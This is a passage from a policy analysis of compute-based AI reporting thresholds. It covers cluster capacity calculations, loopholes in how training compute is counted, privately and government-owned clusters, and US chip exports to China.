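A cluster with a peak of 10²⁰ operations per second completes 10²⁶ operations in 29 days at 40% utilisation, or 19 days at 60%. The condition therefore covered a run of that size only if the customer finished it within about a month at the lower rate, or 19 days at the higher one.

The order did not name a number format, which leaves some doubt about how to count operations. Counted in 8-bit operations, the cluster's peak doubles to 6.4 × 10¹⁹, still well below the 10²⁰ threshold. It exceeds the threshold only if the provider uses the advertised 8-bit figure that assumes the chips skip zeros. A B200 cluster that could perform the same run would also exceed it if the provider counted 4-bit operations. Naming a format would have prevented two providers with identical customers from reaching different answers about whether their clusters exceeded the threshold.

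The order's other reporting duties covered models and computing clusters separately, so either could be reportable without the other. The cluster threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second. At 16-bit precision, reaching it would have taken about 101,000 H100s, which would cost $3.2 billion to $4.0 billion in servers and draw about 140 megawatts. An individual who owned 32,500 chips would have had no cluster to report, and the duty to report models applied to "companies".

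The cloud condition never took effect, but the mistake is easy to repeat in any rule that combines a threshold for total compute with one for computing speed. To cover every run of 10²⁶ FLOP that lasts up to a year at 40% utilisation, the capacity threshold would have to be about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, less than a tenth of the figure in the order.

### What the same capability costs two years later

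The calculation so far has treated 10²⁶ FLOP as a fixed target, but better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate from earlier research that training efficiency doubles every eight months, or increases by a factor of 2.83 a year, which is close to the nine-month doubling already mentioned.

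Newer work suggests faster algorithmic progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test results from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Because many models had taken several of the same tests, they could place every model on a single scale of ability, even models that had no test in common. Their estimate of progress was higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a range from the literature of 3- to 60-fold a year.

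Hardware also gets cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that operations per dollar increase by a factor of about 1.3 each year. Cheaper hardware lets more people afford 10²⁶ FLOP, but their runs still exceed the threshold, whereas better algorithms let a developer train an equally capable model while staying below it.

The table starts from a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today and shows what a developer would need to match it in two years. The middle row uses an illustrative rate within Barnett's range.

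| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute in two years | H100s for 90 days | Rental at $2.80 an hour | Rental if hardware also improves 1.3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,600 | $22 million | $13 million |
| 10 times | 10²⁴ FLOP | 325 | $2 million | $1.2 million |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP | 9 | $55,000 | $32,000 |

In just over two years, at the slowest of these rates, matching a model that crosses the American threshold today would take only enough training compute to cross the European one. Soon afterwards, it would take less than that. The fastest rate is hard to believe as a lasting trend for general ability, because it would mean that a university group with two servers could now reproduce a leading 2024 model from scratch in three months. Rates that high are more plausible for particular skills or short periods.

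Small developers may also gain less than the averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer, and to learning to balance model size against the amount of training data. Both changes save a larger share of compute in larger runs. The compute budgets of notable models grew 4.1 times a year over a similar period, so some of what looks like steady invention may result from that growth. If so, a developer with a small budget benefits less, and progress would slow if the largest runs stopped growing. The paper extrapolates from smaller experiments, so its conclusion is a reason for caution about the table but does not refute it.

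A government can respond by lowering the threshold, and the AI Act allows the Commission to change its threshold. But a lower threshold covers many more developers. At the end of 2024, about 20 known models exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP and hundreds exceeded 10²³. Barnett argues that thresholds would eventually fail if progress continued, for example if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

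### Work that the count can leave out

Developers can also improve a model with computation that a legal definition of training compute may omit. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines how Executive Order 14110 and the AI Act treat several methods of doing this.

Fine-tuning is the easiest case to fix. The order did not say whether fine-tuning counted towards the threshold, so a developer could have trained a model to just below 10²⁶ operations, continued training it on general data and argued that the extra work was fine-tuning. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation, and its Recital 111 lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The three state laws also count fine-tuning.

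Pistillo and Villalobos would count additional training compute only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They derive this figure from a scaling law in which a model's prediction error is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15. Random variation between runs is about 1%, so they treat a 2% fall in error as evidence of real improvement. That takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144 times the compute, or 14.4% more, which they round up to 15%. A model trained with 8.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP would reach the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP with 15% more compute.

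The rule would exempt the many people who make small changes to published models. But it rests on the assumption that small amounts of fine-tuning don't add important abilities. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a technique that greatly improved performance on some tasks using 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. The later training of DeepSeek's R1 used about 20% of the total compute, so it would count under the rule.

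Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", is harder to count. The student can gain much of the teacher's ability, but its own training compute may be far below the threshold. In one set of experiments, the best students matched conventionally trained models with 60% less compute. Microsoft's Orca, which learned from OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4, took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. Reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, has two related techniques. In kickstarting, a trained program guides a new one, which may later surpass it. In one study, the new program caught up in about a tenth of the usual number of steps. In reincarnation, a developer reuses earlier training to speed up a new program, with savings of 10 to 15 times for matching the old one but only 2 to 5 times for surpassing it.

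Neither the order nor the AI Act deals with this kind of reuse directly. In the EU, the compute a teacher uses to generate training data for its student probably counts, since Recital 111 mentions synthetic data, but this is usually much less than the compute used to train the teacher. A developer could train a teacher above the threshold, keep it private and sell only the student. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest covering any student whose teacher was above the threshold, or dividing the threshold by about ten for reused models. The first proposal works only if the regulator knows about the private teacher. The evidence for the second is thin, because many of the savings come from small, old models and the experiments were not designed to measure them.

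A developer can also enlarge an existing model by adding untrained parameters and then training the result. This technique, called model expansion, saves 20% to 76% of the compute needed to train a new model of the same size. The AI Act's cumulative count probably requires adding the compute from both stages, which would cover an expanded model if the total exceeds the threshold. It wouldn't cover one that stays below the threshold but performs like a model above it.

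Training compute does not include inference, the computation a finished model uses to answer a request. A developer can use more of it by having the model reason for longer, or by generating many answers and keeping the best. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute can replace a hundredfold increase in training compute. In mathematics and coding, where a program can often check the answers, using 100,000 to a million times the normal inference compute can replace a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

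They doubt that many developers would use inference to avoid a threshold, because every answer becomes much more expensive. This argument holds well for a company with millions of customers, but less well for a government or private laboratory with a few valuable questions. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP spends 10¹¹ operations on each token it generates, and its owner raises this to 10¹⁴ to match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. The training compute saved would be enough to generate about a trillion tokens, or ten million answers of 100,000 tokens each. A small group of users might never need that many answers, and no training threshold would apply to the compute used to generate them.

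### Buyers who do not need a large run

Some buyers can avoid almost all training by using open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The best of these trail the best closed models by months. Phillips lists cheap open models among the reasons the price of AI output fell in 2026, which suggests that many businesses find them good enough. They may also be good enough for fraud, surveillance or cyberattacks.

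Running and fine-tuning an open model costs far less than any training run discussed so far. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, whereas running it takes only a few, and that the parameters of the top open models occupy about one terabyte. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has slightly more memory than that and costs $320,000 to $420,000, according to IntuitionLabs. Fine-tuning with 10²³ FLOP, 1% of the EU threshold, would add about $200,000 in H100 rental. A buyer could therefore have a modified model not far behind the best for well under a million dollars, without coming near a compute threshold.

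The usual reply is that somebody had to train the open model first, and a threshold applies to that run. Anyone who wants a better model than the published ones still has to carry out a large run of their own. Better algorithms don't change this, because the leading developers use them too, on much larger clusters. If the largest compute budgets kept growing 4.1 times a year, a leading run would go from 10²⁶ FLOP to 1.7 × 10²⁷ in two years. The larger run would take about 546,000 H100s for 90 days and cost $3.3 billion to rent at spring 2026 prices.

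The reply is convincing for an actor who wants to lead, such as a state seeking a military advantage from a model its rivals lack. It does little to address misuse of abilities that are already public. In that case, a report on the original training run can at most give a government time to prepare, which is only a few months if an open model matches the leader that soon. Officials also can't recall a model after its release, since anyone may have kept a copy.

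## Private buyers who own their hardware

A developer that buys chips for a large training run, instead of renting them, doesn't need a cloud provider, so nobody outside the organisation has records of how it uses the chips. The government then depends on the developer's own report or, if the law doesn't require one, on the record of the chip sale.

In the United States, the record of a sale usually stays with the seller because domestic sales need no licence. Some foreign sales are now easier to trace. Morrison Foerster note that the November 2026 export rule covers transfers of advanced chips within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, as well as shipments to those countries. A Singaporean investor may therefore need permission from US officials even to buy a used cluster from another owner in Singapore.

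### Buying, housing and funding a cluster

A buyer with a suitable building can install servers there. The server maker and the electricity company will know about the site, and local planners may too.

Many buyers lease space in a shared data centre, an arrangement called colocation. The tenant owns the servers, and the landlord supplies power, cooling and security. The landlord knows the tenant's name and can roughly estimate the number of chips from the servers' electricity use. But it rents out space rather than computing, so a reporting rule for cloud providers wouldn't normally apply to it.

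A wealthy person can also fund a company that buys the chips. The sale record then names the company, and an official has to identify the backer some other way. Corporate registers sometimes help. In *High-Flyer, the AI quant fund behind China's DeepSeek*, Baptista used Chinese company records to establish that the fund's founder, Liang Wenfeng, owned 55% of it and held 99% of the voting rights. The backer and the company may also be in different countries. *Billionaire Census 2026*, a survey by Imberg and Shaban (2026) for the wealth-data firm Altrata, found that 38.5% of billionaires have a stake in a business headquartered outside their main country of residence.

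### Four private clusters

Private investors and their companies have assembled large clusters several times since 2020. In all four of the best-known cases, they lawfully bought or leased the chips, but the records of these cases differ greatly.

High-Flyer is a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI to make investment decisions. Baptista reports that it started a cluster of 1,100 Nvidia A100s in 2020 for 200 million yuan, and completed another with around 10,000 A100s a year later for 1 billion yuan, or about $138 million. In 2023 the fund announced a research group to pursue artificial general intelligence, and that group became DeepSeek. At 40% utilisation, the larger cluster could have performed 10²⁵ operations in 93 days. It had about half as many A100s as SemiAnalysis estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

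The US government would not have learned about these purchases from licence applications, because it didn't restrict sales of the A100 to China until September 2022. Nvidia or its distributors knew about the orders. Almost all other information came from High-Flyer, which described the clusters on its website and on WeChat and presented its methods at an Nvidia conference in 2022. 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), an interview with Liang, gave the chip counts and costs more than a year before DeepSeek became famous. An official who read Chinese business news could have known about the cluster, but only because its owner chose to publicise it.

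Voluntary publicity is less useful once a company has reason to keep quiet. After DeepSeek's success, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, claimed that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, which it could not have bought legally from the United States. Wang offered no evidence and DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' questions, so the claim could not be confirmed or ruled out from the public record.

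The American investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross set up the Andromeda cluster in 2023 for start-ups they wanted to back. A TIME profile of Gross put its cost at around $100 million, including electricity and cooling, and reported that the investors traded access for shares in the start-ups. By early 2024 the cluster had more than 4,000 chips, according to Upstarts Media's *The $1.5B Compute Startup Helping AI's Hottest Companies Find GPUs*.

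Upstarts Media reports that Andromeda, often cited as a privately owned cluster, leased its capacity from CoreWeave and many other providers. Those providers therefore had billing records, but the records would have listed Andromeda as the customer, and only Andromeda knew which start-up was using the chips. No US rule required Andromeda or the providers to tell the government. Andromeda has since become a separate company that manages tens of thousands of chips, and its chief executive, Wil Moushey, says he can't name the AI laboratories among its clients.

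Voltage Park is a clearer case of ownership. In October 2023 it announced that it had bought about $500 million of Nvidia chips. Its chief executive told Reuters that it had bought 24,000 H100s (*Crypto billionaire's nonprofit buys $500 million of AI data center chips*). The company belongs to the Navigation Fund, a nonprofit founded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Jed McCaleb (Silicon UK, *Nonprofit Plans To Lease 24,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs For AI*). Voltage Park planned sites in Texas, Virginia and Washington (W.Media, *Nonprofit purchases $500 million of AI data center chips*, 2023).

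In the same month, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which included a duty to report large clusters. Even counted as one cluster, Voltage Park's three sites reached only about a quarter of the order's threshold, with a combined peak speed of 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. The government could have learned of the purchase by asking Nvidia or from Voltage Park's announcement. Voltage Park wanted publicity because it was looking for customers to rent its chips. Once it had them, a rule for cloud providers could have applied to it. A buyer who kept 24,000 chips for private use would have had no reason to announce them.

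Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, is by far the largest of the four. *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) gives Epoch AI's estimates for xAI's Colossus site around Memphis: 670,000 AI chips, 1.29 gigawatts of computing load and $48.7 billion of capital. Even if every chip were only as fast as an H100, the site could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than five days.

Many public bodies have learned something about Colossus, mostly because of its electricity use. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, had to approve its grid connection. The last approval on record was for more than 100 megawatts, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). Musk said on 29 November that a new link would add almost a gigawatt. Air-quality regulators knew about the gas turbines that power the site, and *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*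 (Stanciuc, 2026) takes its count from their emails. That dispute is about pollution permits, not chip purchases, but a turbine count also helps analysts estimate a cluster's size.

SpaceX's later filing for its 2026 stock market listing shows that $12.7 billion of its $20.7 billion in capital spending went to AI, according to the investor Tunguz. The Decoder reports that the filing also shows Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, so this owner too has become a provider. None of these disclosures gives the training compute of a model. The cluster reporting rule in the revoked Executive Order 14110 would have required a report on a site of this size.

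The next table shows how long each cluster would take to reach the two main thresholds if its owner used all the chips for one run at 40% utilisation. It assumes that Andromeda's chips were all H100s and that the chips at Colossus were no faster than H100s.

| Cluster | Chips | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-Flyer, 2021 | About 10,000 A100s | 93 days | 2.5 years |
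| Andromeda, early 2024 | 4,000 | 73 days | 2 years |
| Voltage Park, as announced in 2023 | 24,000 H100s | 12 days | 4 months |
| Colossus, September 2026 | 670,000 of several types | 11 hours | 4.4 days |

### How many people could pay

Imberg and Shaban count 3,795 billionaires in 2025. Of these, 1,753 have $1–2 billion, 1,339 have $2–5 billion, 425 have $5–10 billion, 249 have $10–50 billion and 29 have more than $50 billion.

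Most of this money isn't available to spend. On average, 38% of a billionaire's wealth is in listed shares and 34.5% is in private companies. Only 25.8% is liquid, meaning cash or investments that are easy to sell. At that rate, a person with $2 billion, close to the median, would have about $516 million in liquid assets.

The table compares this with the cost of H100s. The ownership figures use August 2026 server prices and add 25% for networking and storage, but leave out the building, electricity and staff.

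| | Cost | Fortune needed if 25.8% is liquid | Billionaires with that much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent chips for 10²⁵ FLOP | $20 million | $78 million | All 3,795 |
| Own a cluster that performs 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days | $127–163 million | $0.5–0.6 billion | All 3,795 |
| Rent chips for 10²⁶ FLOP | $197 million | $0.8 billion | All 3,795 |
| Own a cluster that performs 10²⁶ FLOP in a year | $313–400 million | $1.2–1.6 billion | At least 2,042 |
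| Own a cluster that performs 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days | $1.3–1.6 billion | $5–6 billion | Between 278 and about 700 |

A longer run saves an owner a great deal of money, because a run that lasts a year needs only a quarter as many chips as one that lasts 90 days. It doesn't reduce the bill for someone who rents chips by the hour. More than half the world's billionaires could afford to buy a cluster that performs 10²⁶ operations in a year.

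These numbers are upper estimates in one respect, since few people would spend all their liquid assets on computers. A buyer who spent only a quarter of their liquid assets would need a fortune of about $2.0–2.5 billion for the 10²⁵ cluster, about $5–6 billion for the slower 10²⁶ cluster, and $20–25 billion for the 90-day cluster. Only some of the 278 people with more than $10 billion have enough for the 90-day cluster.

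In another respect the estimates are low, because an owner can also sell listed shares or borrow against them. If listed shares count as available, a fortune of $2.0–2.5 billion is enough for even the 90-day cluster, and as many as 2,000 people have that much. But selling shares can attract attention. In the United States, directors, senior executives and holders of more than 10% of a listed company must publicly report their sales.

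The basic result holds with a different list of billionaires, though the totals change. Forbes (2026) counted 3,428 billionaires in March, fewer than Altrata, but put their combined wealth at $20.1 trillion, compared with Altrata's $15.1 trillion. Forbes found 20 people with at least $100 billion (Bernama, 2026), each of whom could buy the 90-day cluster with less than 2% of their wealth.

The richest people are also the easiest to identify. Gioino (2026), in *There are fewer than 4,000 billionaires worldwide*, names Musk, Larry Page, Sergey Brin, Jeff Bezos, Larry Ellison, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang among them, and all seven made their fortunes from companies that now build AI systems or supply the hardware. Less famous people with a few billion dollars are harder to track. Shaban told Gioino that about 70% of the people who will be worth over $30 million in 2040 aren't in that group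 today, so a list of potential buyers would soon be out of date.

### Why money may not be enough

Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Buyers outside China can also have trouble getting chips, because Nvidia decides whom to supply first in a shortage. Gardizy reported in *Why Nvidia's Favorite Cloud Startup Got $7.5 Billion From Blackstone, Others* that Nvidia allocated scarce chips to CoreWeave, then a small cloud company. A newcomer with plenty of cash but no history of large orders might have to wait. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, and when that runs short, manufacturers can't finish more chips at any price.

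Shortages delay determined buyers more than they stop them. When Andromeda ran out of capacity, its staff called telecoms companies, cryptocurrency miners and computer makers, and Moushey says the common belief that no chips were available was wrong. The unsold servers of November 2026 suggest that chips may now be easier to find, at least for a while.

Power limits large clusters much more than small ones. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), DeepSeek's own description of High-Flyer's second cluster, lists about 1,250 servers at 2,500 watts each. That comes to 3.1 megawatts before cooling and networking, which a large shared data centre can supply. Performing 10²⁶ operations in 90 days on H100s takes 46 megawatts, which may require a new building and grid connection. Building a data centre takes 12 to 24 months, according to Andromeda's *A view from billions of GPU-Hours*.

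Skilled engineers can be harder to get than chips or power. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* has 52 authors, including Liang. High-Flyer's engineers used a cheaper version of the A100, which gave about 83% of the performance of Nvidia's standard system for half the total price. To make this work, they wrote their own software for communication between chips, storage and recovery from hardware failures. A buyer without such a team would have to pay more for standard equipment and would probably get less out of it. Imberg and Shaban found that only 7.5% of billionaires work mainly in technology, so most would have to hire a team or fund an existing company. One of Andromeda's customers told Upstarts Media that Andromeda served as its engineering team, but a private owner who hires this kind of help also has outsiders who know about the cluster.

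Data is a smaller obstacle for a general language model. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens for each parameter. By that rule and the formula C = 6ND, a developer with 10²⁶ FLOP would train a model of about 900 billion parameters on about 18 trillion tokens, slightly more text than Meta used for Llama 3.1. Much of that text can come from the public web, although filtering it well takes skill. A developer who wants a model for medicine or weapons research may find suitable data much harder to obtain.

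The largest projects are also hard to keep out of the news. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney) describes fights over permits and pollution from dozens of gas turbines. *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reports that US voters overwhelmingly rejected data centre projects in the elections of 3 November. Local opposition leads to hearings, lawsuits and press coverage regardless of any compute threshold. A few rows of servers in a leased hall are unlikely to attract such opposition.

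### How large an unreported private cluster could be

Under current law, a private owner in the United States who has no large business, keeps the finished model for personal use and has no safety incident does not have to report a training run of any size, even one of 10²⁸ operations, to the EU or to any of the three states. In practice, the limit is how large the cluster can be before other people notice it.

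A reasonable estimate of that size is about 10,000 H100s. They would fit in about 1,250 servers, as many as High-Flyer had in 2021, and cost roughly $390–500 million, including networking and storage. They would draw about 14 megawatts, which an owner could lease in one large data centre. The seller and the landlord would know about the cluster, but neither would ordinarily have to tell a government. It could perform 10²⁵ operations in a month and 10²⁶ in just under ten months.

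This estimate is uncertain because all the known clusters have owners who wanted publicity or couldn't avoid it. A buyer who kept quiet might manage more than 10,000 chips, especially in an area with many data centres. The owner of a 46-megawatt cluster of 32,500 chips would still have nothing to report, but the utility would have to plan for the load, and the local press might well ask who was using it. A site of several hundred megawatts would almost certainly be noticed.

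Newer hardware lets an owner do more computation at a site of the same size. Ten thousand B200s would draw about 20 megawatts and could perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over four months.

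## Governments that train on their own machines

A government can exempt its own agencies from the laws it passes, whereas a private owner has little say over what the law covers and can keep a cluster unreported only if no law covers it. A government can also classify a project, which makes disclosure a crime, and order or pressure domestic companies to do the work. It can ignore another country's reporting rule, because courts seldom enforce one state's regulations against another state's defence ministry. How much training a reporting rule misses therefore depends on whether the government doing the training wrote the rule, or is an ally or rival of the government that did.

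### The government that wrote the rule

New York and Illinois exclude government agencies from their definitions of a developer, and the EU's AI Act exempts exclusively military systems. A government that exempts its own agencies still has other ways to learn what they do, so the exemption is less serious than it looks. For example, an agency that wants to buy 30,000 chips must request a budget, and the finance ministry and usually some legislators will see the request.

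Classification limits which officials know about a training run. The office that administers a reporting rule may have nobody with clearance for a defence programme, so the people who write AI policy may not know about a run that other officials do. A government can also keep the work secret while publishing details of the machine. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, runs classified simulations of nuclear weapons, but the laboratory publishes that it has about 44,000 AMD processors. Each is roughly as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so at 40% utilisation the machine could perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over two months. Outsiders therefore know that it could carry out a training run of that size, but they wouldn't necessarily know if it had.

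### How much computing governments own

Governments used to own many of the leading machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, each with at least 1% of the performance of the fastest system when it began operating. In January 2019, Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had the most chips of the leading machines, with 27,648 Nvidia V100s. It could in theory have performed 10²⁵ operations in about 12 weeks. By March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, which was more than 50 times as fast.

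In Epoch AI's dataset, companies' share of total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public sector's share fell below 20%. Epoch AI estimates that public capacity still grew 1.8 times a year, compared with 2.7 times for private clusters. The United States had about 75% of the total performance and China had 15%. These national shares include company-owned machines, and they don't show who uses the machines, since many are open to remote customers.

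The dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Pilz and colleagues drew mainly on company announcements, the voluntary Top500 ranking, and records of notable AI models. A secret government cluster would not appear in any of these, so the public-sector figure reflects only what governments have disclosed.

The Chinese entries are even weaker. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats them as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. Outsiders cannot check them, because Epoch AI protects its sources by removing the names of Chinese clusters from the public version and rounding the values to one significant figure. However, a separate method produces similar national shares. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production to estimate that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to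 the United States and about 10% to China.

Ownership records put a rough ceiling on how much computing power governments could be hiding. According to Epoch AI, the world had about 15 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of it. That leaves about 4 million for everyone else. A secret government fleet as large as a leading company's would be hard to fit into that remainder, but the 32,500 H100s needed to perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would be less than 1% of it.

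### Allied governments

Many governments now pay for their own computing infrastructure. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a survey by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, found that 59% of the government-backed AI projects it tracked were for infrastructure such as data centres and supercomputers. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. Another 32% of the tracked projects were for developing or adapting models, so some of these governments plan to train models as well as host them.

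The largest plans are in the Gulf. Stargate UAE is a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, the first part of a five-gigawatt campus that the Emirati company G42 is to build and operate with several US companies. Epoch AI classifies its ownership as partly public and partly private. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a gigawatt would power about 700,000 H100s, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in just over four days. If the Emirati government trained a model there for its own use, it would not have to notify the European Commission or any of the three American states.

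The US government would still know about the chips. The November 2026 export rule restored licence requirements for three groups of countries, as Morrison Foerster explain, and the United Arab Emirates is in one of them. An exporter therefore has to tell US officials who will receive the chips. The US companies that help to operate the campus are also subject to US law.

Close allies such as Germany and Japan are outside these groups, and their governments can generally buy American chips without a licence. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created a worldwide licensing system, but the Commerce Department said that May that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and removed most of it in November 2026. The United States depends on what these allied governments choose to share. That may be enough in practice because the allies trust each other, but they have no duty to disclose a military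 training run.

### China's domestic supply

China is the rival with the most computing power, and part of its supply doesn't come through foreign sellers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main chip designer, made 800,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship. But after official Nvidia exports to China paused, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

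The main limit on production is high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly, because Chinese manufacturers make little of it. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 used Korean memory and processor parts from TSMC in Taiwan. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign parts in 2026. If Huawei can get only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

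These percentages matter a great deal in a race with American companies but much less for reaching a compute threshold. Chips equivalent to 880,000 H100s could carry out 27 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once, each lasting 90 days. If Huawei's less mature software halved utilisation, they could still carry out 13. Even 1% of Nvidia's 2026 output would be enough for seven such runs.

Chinese developers have begun to train large models on domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a statement by Meituan, a food delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them. At 20 tokens per parameter, training it would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP if the model used every parameter for each token. Most models this large use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so the actual figure may be well below the American threshold.

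The Chinese state also plans data centres directly. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes a national programme to build computing capacity in western China. In 2023, a year into the programme, China had 14 national supercomputing centres and 60 "intelligent computing centres". The goal for 2025 was 3 × 10²⁰ operations per second. That figure counts 32-bit operations and covers the whole country's capacity, so it can't be converted into a number of possible training runs.

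One large site using Chinese chips is at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents, that its computing equipment draws 170 megawatts, and that it cost $6.4 billion. At 40% utilisation, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in 36 days. Huawei owns the chips, but company ownership gives foreign governments little reassurance. Chinese officials already tell companies which chips to use for which work, and they could direct a company to train a model for the state.

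### Lawful exports to China

China also buys American chips with US permission. In January 2026 BIS began judging licence applications case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. Its default had been to refuse them. The change covers only chips below 21,000 TPP with memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, shipped from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still refuses by default when Chinese-headquartered companies apply for chips for data centres in other countries.

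To qualify, the exporter has to meet several conditions, which BIS set out in the rule:

- **Volume.** The total processing performance of a product's exports to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to US customers for domestic use since the product's launch. If American customers had received two million H200s, for instance, one million could go to China. The exporter must also show that the sales won't delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them.
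- **Testing.** An independent laboratory with headquarters in the United States must confirm the chips' specifications there before export. It may test a sample from each shipment, and it can have no financial interest in the sale.
- **Users.** The chips may not go to military or military-intelligence users, and such users may not have remote access to them. The customer checks and the list of remote users that the rule requires serve to enforce this ban. A buyer that rents out the chips also may not pass models trained on them to undisclosed users without permission.

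These conditions give US officials much more information than they have about a private cluster in Texas. Officials learn who will hold the chips, how the site is protected and who will use it remotely. But the exporter doesn't have to state the size of any planned training run, and the volume cap isn't tied to a training threshold. The laboratory test confirms that a chip is no faster than the exporter claims, but it doesn't show how the chip will be used.

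The conditions on users also depend on information from the buyer. An American exporter has no independent way to learn who logs in to a data centre in Shenzhen, and a Chinese company may be unable to refuse a request from its own government. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said the official in charge of BIS pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, which is another reason for doubt.

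### What the United States approved and what arrived

Export licence applications are normally confidential, but in November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a power under the export-control law to publish data on them. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS approved more than 879,000. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) gives the period as December 2025 to May 2026 and names four of the buyers. The table shows how long each buyer would need for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation if all its approved chips were H200s, which match the H100 in speed.

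| Buyer | Chips approved | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 20 days |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 39 days |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 68 days |
| BYD | 4,000 | 2 years |

All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. The January rule prohibits sales to military end users, but it uses the export regulations' definition of that term, and BIS evidently didn't treat being on the Pentagon's list as disqualifying.

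If all 879,000 chips were H200s, they would provide about as much computing power as Huawei's whole output for 2026. Far fewer have reached Chinese data centres. In July the head of BIS told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal" so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By then the main obstacle was China's own import licensing, which is decided case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that companies had to keep most of their US-approved allowance outside the mainland.

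AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, said that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each, enough for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in a month. Chinese officials had reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should favour Chinese chips for running finished models. This policy reduces dependence on the United States and reserves the best foreign chips for training, which compute thresholds are meant to detect.

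Nvidia then stopped shipping. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China in the quarter ending 25 October but had no current plans to ship more, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $25,000 to $50,000 a chip, those sales would be 48,000 to 96,000 chips, far fewer than the reported stockpile in Hong Kong. The difference is unexplained, but Nvidia may have sold some of the stockpiled chips earlier or not yet counted them as sales.

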